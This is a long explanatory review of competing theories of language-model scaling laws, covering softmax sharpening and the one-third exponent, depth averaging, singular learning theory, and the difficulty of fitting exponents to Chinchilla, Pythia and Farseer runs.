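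It does depend on the size of the scores, which must be large enough to give sharp predictions but still much smaller than the target requires. In a toy network with flat target probabilities, the loss fell roughly exponentially instead. For language models, Liu and colleagues estimated that sharp predictions begin at a score size of about 4.55 and that the target is at least 6.87. If the target is close to that minimum, the output layer has little room between the two limits. Both estimates also treat the scores as independent random numbers, which real scores may not be.

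The loss of the Pythia models nevertheless fell as predicted. Once a fitted floor was subtracted from each model's loss, the curves for different sizes lay on top of one another, with exponents close to 1/3. OLMo, another family of open models, gave similar results. But Pythia's output scores grew at the predicted rate only at first, then levelled off while the loss kept falling.

A later paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), offers an explanation by showing that the same exponent can arise from any softmax that has to become sharp, wherever it is in the network and for almost any loss function. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each earlier token gets, also uses softmax. In the largest Pythia model, scores inside some attention heads, which each compute one set of these weights, kept growing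 roughly as t^(1/3) late in training.

They also trained a model with 160 million parameters to copy the raw output scores of an already trained one, using squared error, so the output softmax played no part. The output scores levelled off, but some attention scores kept growing, and late in training the loss curve still had an exponent of about 1/3. The output softmax therefore can't be the only cause, as the earlier paper had suggested. The evidence that attention is also a cause is less direct, because it comes from matching growth rates and not from training a language model whose attention had no need to sharpen.

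Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) reached the same exponent for a simple classifier in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. They included the random noise that comes from training on a few examples at a time, and found that both the loss and the share of wrong answers fall as t^(-1/3). Lowering the learning rate during training moved the exponent for wrong answers towards 1/2 but made the loss fall more slowly.

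They also show how the one-third law can coexist with a law set by the data. Suppose a task consists of many sub-tasks whose frequencies follow a power law, as in the quanta theory. The error on each sub-task falls with an exponent of 1/3, but the total error falls with the smaller of 1/3 and the quanta theory's data exponent. A data exponent below 1/3 therefore hides the one-third law. The law reappears when a model stops learning rarer sub-tasks and only improves on those it has already learned. Kühn and colleagues state that they are not claiming the structure of the data is irrelevant.

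### Depth: layers that average out errors

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to a token's vector. Additional layers could help by building on concepts from earlier layers, by dividing one smooth transformation into finer steps, or by separately approximating the same transformation so that their errors partly cancel. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) concluded that most layers in language models do the last of these.

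When ℓ layers work by averaging, each contributes an error proportional to 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of their number, and the total error is proportional to √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Since the loss grows as the square of a small error, it is proportional to 1/ℓ. The loss would fall much faster with depth if the layers divided a smooth transformation into steps. The error per step would then be proportional to 1/ℓ², and the same calculation gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³. If layers built on one another's concepts, the benefit of depth would depend on the data.

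To see which pattern language models follow, the researchers measured how far each layer turned a token's vector. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers turned the vectors of 99.6% of tokens by similar, small angles. In deeper models, each layer turned them less, by an average angle roughly proportional to 1/ℓ. If layers mainly built on one another's concepts, a deeper model should instead repeat the early steps of a shallower one and then add new steps. Updates from neighbouring layers also pointed in largely unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path they would point in similar directions.

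Experiments with toy networks supported this reading, but they also showed that an exponent of 1 isn't conclusive. Networks of 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate a 128-layer network. When its layers were unrelated, the loss fell as 1/ℓ. When the layers were identical, which makes the transformation smooth, the exponent was also about 1 early in training and rose to 3 only after longer training.

Layers can still specialise to some extent. In the largest Pythia model, one group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group used it to complete a sentence with "Seattle". If a model has many more layers than distinct functions, extra layers mostly enlarge the existing groups, and averaging within each group still gives 1/ℓ.

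It is less clear why layers should do such similar work. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, suggest that softmax attention is responsible. They trained toy networks to find the two items in a context most similar to a query and average their labels. Without softmax, extra layers stopped helping after the first one or two, but with it the reducible loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every data spectrum they tried. Softmax let each layer pick out the relevant items directly, so the network learned strong and weak directions in the data at the same rate.

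In the experiment's main design, the output is by construction an average of separate predictions, one from each layer, so the experiment explains less about averaging than it first appears to. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs, but Peng and colleagues say the mechanism need not be universal or dominant.

### The combined formula

Liu and Gore add the three penalties together:

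L = L0 + c_t/t^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ,

where c_t, c_m and c_ℓ are the coefficients for training time, width and depth. Three steps lead from here to the exponent for compute:

1. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number, the width and depth penalties are smallest in total when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth then grow in proportion, each as N^(1/3), so the two penalties combine into c_N/N^(1/3).
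2. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the first penalty becomes c_D/D^(1/3).
3. With parameter and data exponents of 1/3, the compute-optimal split gives a compute exponent of 1/6.

The result is Hoffmann's formula with both exponents fixed at 1/3 and the size penalty split into separate terms for width and depth. From the Chinchilla experiments, Liu and Gore estimated c_D = 1,084, c_m = 381, c_ℓ = 2.98 and L0 = 1.785. Chinchilla had a width of 8,192, 80 layers and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives penalties of 0.097 for data, 0.047 for width and 0.037 for depth. Adding L0 gives a total loss of 1.97, the same as the corrected Chinchilla formula.

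With the same coefficients, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 keeps the reducible loss within 5% of its minimum, which agrees with the older observation that a transformer's shape has little effect on its loss.

### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three model families: Pythia, the Chinchilla experiments, and Farseer, which a different team designed and trained. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients. As a check, they also let the exponents vary.

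| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Exponent when free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 4 of 8 models | Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 of 245 runs | Tokens | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, 235 of 245 runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, 235 of 245 runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer, 324 of 404 runs | Tokens | 1/3 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer, 324 of 404 runs | Parameters | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

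The fitted exponents are close to the predictions, but the Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors below the predicted 1, and the Farseer parameter exponent is about three below the predicted 1/3. The error margins are probably too narrow. The earlier depth paper fitted the same kind of formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and obtained a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 and a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, compared with a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01 here.

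The choice of runs may explain some of the difference. Liu and Gore left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, because the formula should hold only for well-trained models. That is reasonable, but they set both cutoffs by minimizing the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients, which tends to keep runs that agree with the formula.

The results for width and depth are the least secure. For Pythia, three constants (c_m, c_ℓ and L0) were estimated from only six models, after the two smallest were excluded. Farseer's models can't be used to separate the effects of width and depth, because both increase in exact proportion. The evidence for separate exponents therefore comes mainly from Chinchilla.

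The evidence for the compute exponent is weaker than it looks. The best loss at each compute budget followed C^(-1/6) almost perfectly for both Chinchilla and Farseer, but Liu and Gore found each of those best points by fitting a curve that already assumed exponents of 1/3. They then fixed the compute exponent at 1/6 and adjusted the remaining constants.

Even so, the practical forecast changes little, because Farseer's free exponents imply a compute exponent of 0.161 instead of 0.167. The fits give good reason to use 1/3 and 1/6 as approximations for models like these, but much less reason to believe that the exponents are exactly universal. Liu and Gore suggest that the smaller data exponents Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from text apply earlier in training, before the model's predictions become sharp.

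### Better coefficients or a steeper curve

If Liu and Gore are right, current language models form a single universality class, meaning that they share the same exponents, and changing the text, the optimizer or the details of the architecture affects only the coefficients. They cite the example of Muon, a newer optimizer that seems to give a constant-factor gain. They also expect the same exponents in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

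Better coefficients could still be worth a great deal. In the combined formula, the compute needed to reach a given reducible loss is proportional to

c_D³ × c_m² × c_ℓ,

provided the developer readjusts the model's shape and the split between size and data. Halving the data coefficient would therefore save a factor of eight in compute at every scale. Halving the width coefficient would save a factor of four, and halving the depth coefficient a factor of two.

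The data coefficient is also the easiest for developers to change, since it depends on the learning rate, the number of tokens per training step and the optimizer. Its estimated value is 918 for Farseer, 1,084 for Chinchilla and about 2,180 for Pythia. Liu and Gore think Pythia's value is high partly because its training used a large, constant number of tokens per step. The comparison is rough, as the model families differ in their training and test texts, but it suggests that ordinary training choices may matter a lot. The theory also treats the number of useful training steps, not the supply of new text, as the limit on progress, so reusing text could keep lowering the loss if the text is good and varied enough.

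A steeper curve would require removing one of the mechanisms. The formula makes it possible to calculate what each change would be worth:

| Change | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 64× |
| Depth penalty falls exponentially | 1/5 | 32× |
| Time exponent rises from 1/3 to 1 | 1/4 | 16× |
| Depth and time penalties both fall exponentially | 1/2 | 4× |

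The second row gives the exponent of 1/5 that Liu expects if layers build on one another's results. In that case the depth penalty soon becomes negligible, and extra parameters can go almost entirely into width. N then grows as m², so the parameter exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The last row gives Liu's most optimistic value.

The papers suggest several ways to attempt such changes. Reusing layers in a loop might make a network more likely to build on its earlier results. A better optimizer might compensate for the shrinking gradient. A network could choose a group of tokens before choosing a token within it, so that it doesn't need one sharp distribution over the whole vocabulary. Architectures could also restrict which positions attention covers, so that attention needs less sharpening. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that no such change will help, because selecting a few relevant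 items from a great many may be essential to intelligence. None of these papers shows a language model with a better exponent.

The evidence that other universality classes exist comes from a toy model. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed amount, with squared error as the loss and no softmax. When the network had a separate dimension for every feature, it learned common features first, and the exponent for training time depended on the data, with a theoretical value of only 0.09 in one case. When the network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions, the exponent was about 1 for all the data they tried. The compression mixed the features together, so the network learned rare and common ones at the same time.

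An exponent of 1 would be a large improvement on 1/3, but Chen and colleagues observed it only in the middle of training, before the network's limited width stopped further progress. They also haven't derived its value. Their network contains no softmax, so it avoids the problem that slows language models. Replacing the output softmax with squared error isn't enough to reproduce the gain in a transformer. In the copying experiment with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, attention still left a tail with an exponent of about 1/3.

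## Singular learning theory and learning in stages

Singular learning theory (SLT) starts from the fact that many parameter settings of a neural network give exactly the same function. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for example, its input weights can take any values without changing the function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT as a branch of Bayesian statistics for models with this property. AI safety researchers, including Murfet, have since applied it to language models, hoping to detect when a model acquires new internal structure during training. They have developed SLT further than any other theory of learning, but it doesn't yet explain scaling laws.

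### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one parameter setting. It gives every setting a weight, which is larger the better that setting predicts the training data. A region of parameter space can therefore gain weight in two ways: by containing a setting that fits very well, or by containing a great many that fit almost as well. The free energy, F, is the negative logarithm of a region's total weight, so the learner favours the region where F is lowest. Watanabe showed that for a large number of training examples, n,

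F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss of the best setting in the region and λ is the learning coefficient.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ. If moving a parameter by u from its best value raises the loss by u², the parameter has to stay within √ε of that value, and it adds 1/2 to λ. If the move raises the loss by only u⁴, the parameter adds 1/4, and a parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A model with d parameters has λ = d/2 if the data determine all of them, and a lower λ if some are redundant.

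The logarithm comes from the same volume. A setting's weight falls exponentially with n times its excess loss, so only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum matter. Their volume is proportional to n^(-λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n plus a constant.

With few examples, the learner may end up with a simple solution that has a low λ, even if it is inaccurate. As n increases, nL grows much faster than log n, and a more accurate but more complex solution eventually replaces it. In SLT, this switch is called a phase transition.

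### A worked example

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated such a switch for a tiny version of Anthropic's toy model, with six features and two dimensions. In one solution, the vectors of five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. This solution has a loss of 0.06874 and a learning coefficient of 7. In another solution, all six vectors form a hexagon, which lowers the loss to 0.04819. Storing the sixth feature fixes three more parameters, so the learning coefficient rises by 3/2, to 8.5.

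The hexagon's loss is therefore lower by 0.02055 per example, but its penalty is larger by 1.5 log n. It also has an added constant penalty of 2.75, because the prior gives more weight to small parameters and the hexagon's are larger.

| Examples, n | Saving from the better fit | Cost of the extra complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8.2 | 11.7 | Pentagon, by about 34 to 1 |
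| 601 | 12.35 | 12.35 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 13.1 | Hexagon, by about 1,700 to 1 |

When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the Bayesian learner's actual distribution, the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. This is close to the formula's prediction, given that the formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data.

### From one solution to a power law

The free energy also determines how fast the learner improves between switches. Each new example raises F, on average, by the learner's loss on that example. The expected loss is therefore the slope of nL + λ log n, which is L + λ/n. For a fixed solution, the excess loss falls as 1/n, as in the variance-limited regime of Bahri and colleagues. With this exponent of 1, halving the excess loss takes twice as much data. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for data is only 0.366, so language models need about 6.6 times as much.

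The slow power law would have to come from a long series of switches to increasingly complex solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that the best solution with learning coefficient λ has a reducible loss of λ^(-s). The free energy is then lowest when λ grows roughly as n^(1/(s+1)), and the reducible loss falls roughly as n^(-s/(s+1)). This has the same form as the data exponent in the theory of quanta, a/(a+1), with complexity in place of the number of quanta. A value of s near 0.58 would reproduce the Chinchilla exponent. But SLT does not determine s, which depends on the solutions a particular network can represent and how well each one predicts text.

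No paper appears to have derived the scaling laws of neural networks from SLT, and Liu and Gore don't list it among the existing explanations. The nearest results use other methods. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves that a shallow network can learn the parts of a task one after another while its total loss follows a power law. If the strength of the pth part is proportional to p^(-β), the loss falls with training time as t^(-(2β−1)/β). *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) also gets a power law by adding up many sudden steps. Both assume a power law in the task or the data, as the theory of quanta does.

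Some researchers hope to derive scaling laws from SLT, but no one has done so yet. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organization that applies SLT to AI safety, wrote in the essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* that with luck SLT might lead to a "grand unified theory of scaling". In a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he compared scaling laws to the gas laws, which physicists found by experiment and later explained by the motion of molecules.

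### Stages in small transformers

Experiments have made more progress on the stages themselves. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its learning coefficient throughout training. They used a method from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025). The method moves the parameters around at random, while pulling them towards low loss and towards their starting point, and records how much the loss rises on average. If many nearby settings work equally well, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

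Hoogland and colleagues treated each plateau in the estimate as a boundary between stages. They then looked for changes in what the model could do and how it worked.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, using their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention to the previous token |
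| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No major change found |

Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They let the model continue a pattern that appears only in its prompt, which is a simple form of in-context learning. The heads involved began to pass information to one another during the second stage, before this ability was visible in the model's behaviour.

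A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from pairs of inputs and outputs in its prompt. For the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer close to zero, the best guess without using the examples. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Later it became worse at handling unusually large inputs, while many weights in its final normalization layer fell to zero and the estimated learning coefficient dropped sharply.

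Similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting values. The estimates are useful because they can reveal a change that nobody knew to look for. But despite the word "drives" in the paper's title, the experiments show only that changes in the learning coefficient coincide with changes in the model. The estimate fell during the language model's third stage, whereas the standard switch in SLT goes from a lower coefficient to a higher one. A fall at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider such stages unexplained.

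Five stages are far too few to produce a smooth power law. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to create separate plateaus. The many small switches a scaling law would require could happen within the stages, where this method can't distinguish them.

### Larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated learning coefficients in much larger models, the Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They then rounded each model's parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Models with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer rounding, as SLT predicts, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). This is an independent check that the estimates reflect complexity. However, 0.5 nats is about three times Chinchilla's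 entire reducible loss, so the test is coarse compared with the improvements that scaling laws describe. Other thresholds gave similar results. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses a related quantity, susceptibility, which measures how parts of a model respond to a small change in the data. Grouping tokens by these responses gave 510 clusters in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Tokens from the same cluster tended to have similar responses in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the clusters probably reflect patterns in the text. A direct search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps partly because sampling becomes harder as models grow.

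The most demanding test so far compares the geometry with a mechanism that researchers identified by other means. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters chooses the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. They first altered the outputs of the model's components to find which ones were responsible. Then, at 154 points in training, they measured how steeply the loss rose when they changed the parameters of each of the model's 144 components.

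Changes in this steepness tracked changes in a component's effect on the task, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and two other geometric measures were better at picking out individual components. The steepness is ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without SLT. Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard estimator. At its usual settings, it moved weights by several times their size and changed the model's predictions. Restricting it enough to preserve the predictions left an estimate that reflected only the sampler's built-in assumptions. It is therefore doubtful whether estimates in large models describe the immediate surroundings of the trained parameters, which the theory is about.

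### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, or do well on data they haven't seen. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 images, even though it could also fit those images with functions that fail on new images. Proponents of SLT had suggested that learning favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, that these are simple functions, and that simple functions generalize.

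Skalse rejected the second of these claims, because the learning coefficient depends on how a model's parameters encode a function. He described a 15-parameter model of polynomials up to the fourth degree, in which the coefficients of higher powers are products of more parameters. He reasoned that this redundancy would bias the model toward x⁴ over a simpler function that fits the same data. SLT applies to this model as much as to a neural network, so it can't by itself explain why networks do better. Skalse's own explanation is that neural networks have far more parameter settings for simple functions than for complex ones. He argued that SLT adds nothing once this is assumed.

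Murfet wasn't sure that the learning coefficients in this example were what Skalse said, but agreed that such a model could exist. He thought SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all, because the error depends on λ and not on the number of parameters, but that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. He accepted that some popular accounts had blurred this difference, and wrote that SLT is "not yet a theory of deep learning". He thought it was mainly useful for explaining phase transitions and the structure that emerges from them, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

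Other proponents called the polynomial example pathological because its redundancies are largely the same for every function, whereas a neural network has more of them when it represents a simple function. For instance, if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and therefore a lower learning coefficient than if it needed all four. Skalse replied that this explains good generalization only if small networks resemble the processes that generate real data.

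The criticism also applies to scaling laws. The free energy formula can rank solutions whose losses and learning coefficients are known, but a scaling exponent depends on the whole range of available solutions, which is determined by the architecture and the data.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian inference. Skalse doesn't think this is a serious problem for SLT, because he considers the two similar in practice. Murfet thinks the gap is wider, and Hoogland writes in his essay that it is his biggest source of doubt.

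A Bayesian learner compares all regions of parameter space at once, so the amount of data alone determines which one it favours. Gradient descent moves in small steps from its current position, so it may not reach a better solution that is far away or behind a barrier of high loss. Chen and colleagues never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon when they trained the toy model by gradient descent. They saw other switches, including one from a square to a pentagon, and each fall in the loss came with a rise in the estimated learning coefficient. They conjectured that every switch during training corresponds to a Bayesian one, even though some Bayesian switches never happen in training. For two of the switches they observed, they couldn't tell whether a Bayesian counterpart existed.

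Work on extending SLT from Bayesian learners to gradient descent is at an early stage. *Dead Directions* (2026) extends SLT to the path that training takes, including how quickly different optimizers approach a redundant solution. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still lists as a central open question whether SLT can predict which solutions gradient descent selects. So even if someone derived the power law for a Bayesian learner, they would still have to show that it holds for language models.

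## Whether the measurements can tell the theories apart

Singular learning theory doesn't predict a value for any scaling exponent, so measured exponents can't test it yet. The other theories do, but their predictions differ. For the data exponent, one theory predicts 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of text and another predicts 1/3 from softmax, and measurements of language models seem to confirm both. The theories may apply under different conditions, but the measured exponent also depends heavily on how researchers fit the curve.

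### Why a good fit proves little

Nobody can measure the irreducible loss of natural text directly, so researchers usually estimate it from the same curve as the exponent. Suppose a model's loss is 2.9 nats on some amount of data, 2.5 on eight times as much and 2.3 on 64 times as much. The exponent then depends on the irreducible loss they assume:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at the three points | Exponent, first eightfold increase | Exponent, second eightfold increase |
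|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2.9, 2.5, 2.3 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If the irreducible loss is 2.1, the exponent is exactly 1/3. If it is 1.9, the exponent averages about 0.2 and the line on a log-log plot bends slightly. The bend would rule out 1.9 if the losses were exact, but changing each loss by only 0.015 nats, to 2.885, 2.515 and 2.285, removes it and gives a power law with an exponent of 0.23. A fourth measurement, with eight times as much data as the third, would make the two fits easier to separate, because the 2.1 fit predicts a loss of 2.20 and the 1.9 fit predicts 2.14.

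Real fits show the same effect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refits the six Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues had used to test the theory of quanta. Including an irreducible loss in the fit nearly doubled the exponent from its original 0.083 and reduced the squared error almost tenfold.

Even fits that include an irreducible loss can be ambiguous. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla runs. They fitted the usual formula with five constants, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure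 missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

### The Chinchilla replication

The best-known fitting error is the one corrected in the Chinchilla formula. Besiroglu and colleagues read each run's model size and compute from the position of its point in a published plot, and estimated its loss to within about 0.01 nats from the point's colour. They left out five outliers, which were trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the formula to the other 240 runs.

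| Constant | Original estimate | New estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| Parameter exponent | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| Data exponent | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

As in the example above, a higher irreducible loss came with a higher exponent. Hoffmann's group had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped too early. They also rounded the data exponent to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

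The early stop also made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann's group estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the estimate with 115 points from the published figure and obtained an interval more than 40 times as wide.

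The softmax theory predicts an exponent of 1/3, which lies between the old and new data exponents, and Liu and Gore describe both as close to it. But if the standard error is 0.02, the old value is more than two standard errors below 1/3 and the new one is 1.6 standard errors above it. Counting both values as agreement is therefore not a demanding test of the theory.

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the formula fits poorly. When they fitted a separate data curve for each model size in the Chinchilla runs, most exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, and the squared error was about a sixth as large. Separate curves have many more constants, so they were bound to fit better. But a small neural network trained to predict the loss also had nearly half the formula's error on runs it hadn't seen. The difference may be modest for forecasting, since the neural network implies a compute exponent of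 0.16, compared with the formula's 0.178. It matters more for the theories, because if the data exponent changes with model size, they have no single value to explain.

### Other sources of error

Many model families use the same number of training tokens per parameter at every size, so parameters and data grow together and their effects are hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that the uncertainty of the size coefficient grows as the exponents for size and data get closer. Halving the difference between them roughly doubles the smallest possible standard error. If both exponents are exactly 1/3, as Liu and Gore propose, the two coefficients can't be estimated separately from such a family.

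The way researchers count parameters also changes the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with widths from 64 to 2,048. The smallest has about 98,000 parameters in its layers and 3.2 million in its embedding, the table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The largest has about 100 million in each. Model size therefore grows a thousandfold across this range if the count excludes the embedding, but only about sixtyfold if it includes it. When they excluded the embedding from the count, the best model size grew as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's C^0.73. When they included it, parameters and tokens grew at nearly the same rate, as in the Chinchilla results. This supports Pearce and Song's explanation of the disagreement between those studies.

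Learning-rate schedules also complicate the comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. A model stopped partway through its schedule therefore tends to do worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. Hoffmann's group used different schedules for different runs. Because the softmax theory measures training time by the sum of the learning rates, Liu and colleagues suggested that the different schedules were why the Chinchilla data exponent was 0.28 instead of 1/3. But the corrected exponent is above 1/3, so the gap they were explaining came largely from the fitting error.

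The fitted constants also depend on which points are included. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the constants were sensitive to the range of scales in nearly all their fits and in the Chinchilla data. Their published confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

### Two predictions for the data exponent

Cagnetta and colleagues measured exponents close to their predictions on TinyStories and WikiText, but the exponent for training time in the Pythia models is close to 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories are right, but for different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, so softmax is only weakly nonlinear and the data determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become sharp and the one-third law applies.

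There is some evidence for two stages. In the toy network of Liu and colleagues, the one-third law appeared only when the target predictions were sharp, and in Pythia it described only the later part of training. But this doesn't show that the early exponent matches the one predicted from language statistics. A proper test would require the entropy and correlation exponents, γ and β, of Pythia's training text, but the published values are for TinyStories and WikiText.

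The proposal also does not fit well with the measurements of Cagnetta and colleagues. Their exponents come from separate, fully tuned models, not from the early part of long training runs. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent fell as the datasets grew instead of rising towards 1/3.

One pass over D tokens can't give a lower loss than the best possible training on the same tokens. If the reducible loss from the best possible training falls only as D^(-0.19), the loss from a single pass can't keep falling as D^(-1/3) indefinitely. The one-third law could take over permanently only if the limit set by the text also began to fall faster. That would require entropy to fall faster with context length, or correlations to fade more slowly, over long distances than over short ones.

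Much of the conflict might instead come from the irreducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues didn't subtract it from their learning curves or from the entropies they used to estimate γ. The predicted and measured exponents may therefore both be too low and still agree with each other. For the prediction to reach 1/3, γ would have to be about 0.59 instead of 0.325 on TinyStories, and about 0.63 instead of 0.265 on WikiText. These increases are large but not impossible, since leaving out the irreducible loss roughly halved the Pythia exponent. Refitting both the entropy and the learning curves with an irreducible loss would show how much of the conflict remains.

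### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues also tested whether a scaling law needs a power law in the data. They used random walks on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. At each step, a walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current node. Treating each node as a token turns the walk into a simple artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it.

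Their main graph had 8,192 nodes with about 13 neighbours each, and any two nodes were equally likely to share an edge. Every node's number of neighbours was close to the average, and correlations along the walk faded exponentially, so neither followed a power law. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes to predict the next node, tried 14 learning rates with three random starting points each, and kept the best result.

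The loss still followed power laws, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted much worse, with about 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data. The power law for data is less surprising because a program that simply counted how often each node follows another would also produce one, with a reducible loss proportional to 1/D. That is an exponent of 1, so the transformers improved more slowly with data than counting would.

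The power law for parameters is harder to explain. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to train and reach a given loss in fewer steps. They think small models could often represent a better solution than the one they learn. If so, finding the best training method for each size might eliminate the power law for parameters.

They then trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the previous one, with probabilities taken from web pages. Trained transformers with one or two layers generated the next datasets, and the last dataset was real web text. All the runs below used a context of 50 tokens and the same training setup.

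| Training data | Estimated irreducible loss (nats) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | – | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Barkeshli and colleagues emphasize that the parameter exponent falls steadily as the text becomes more complex, but in these runs it stops falling at text from a two-layer transformer. They measured a lower value of 0.35 for real text, but with a different training setup and context length. The data exponent changes little from one kind of text to the next, and fitting uncertainty could explain much of the difference among the last four values.

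The results are a problem for both families of theories. Power laws in the data can't be necessary for scaling laws, although they might still develop in the network's internal activations, which Barkeshli and colleagues didn't measure. The exponents also aren't universal. On a smaller random graph of the same kind, with about 1,000 nodes, the parameter exponent was 0.67 instead of 1.03.

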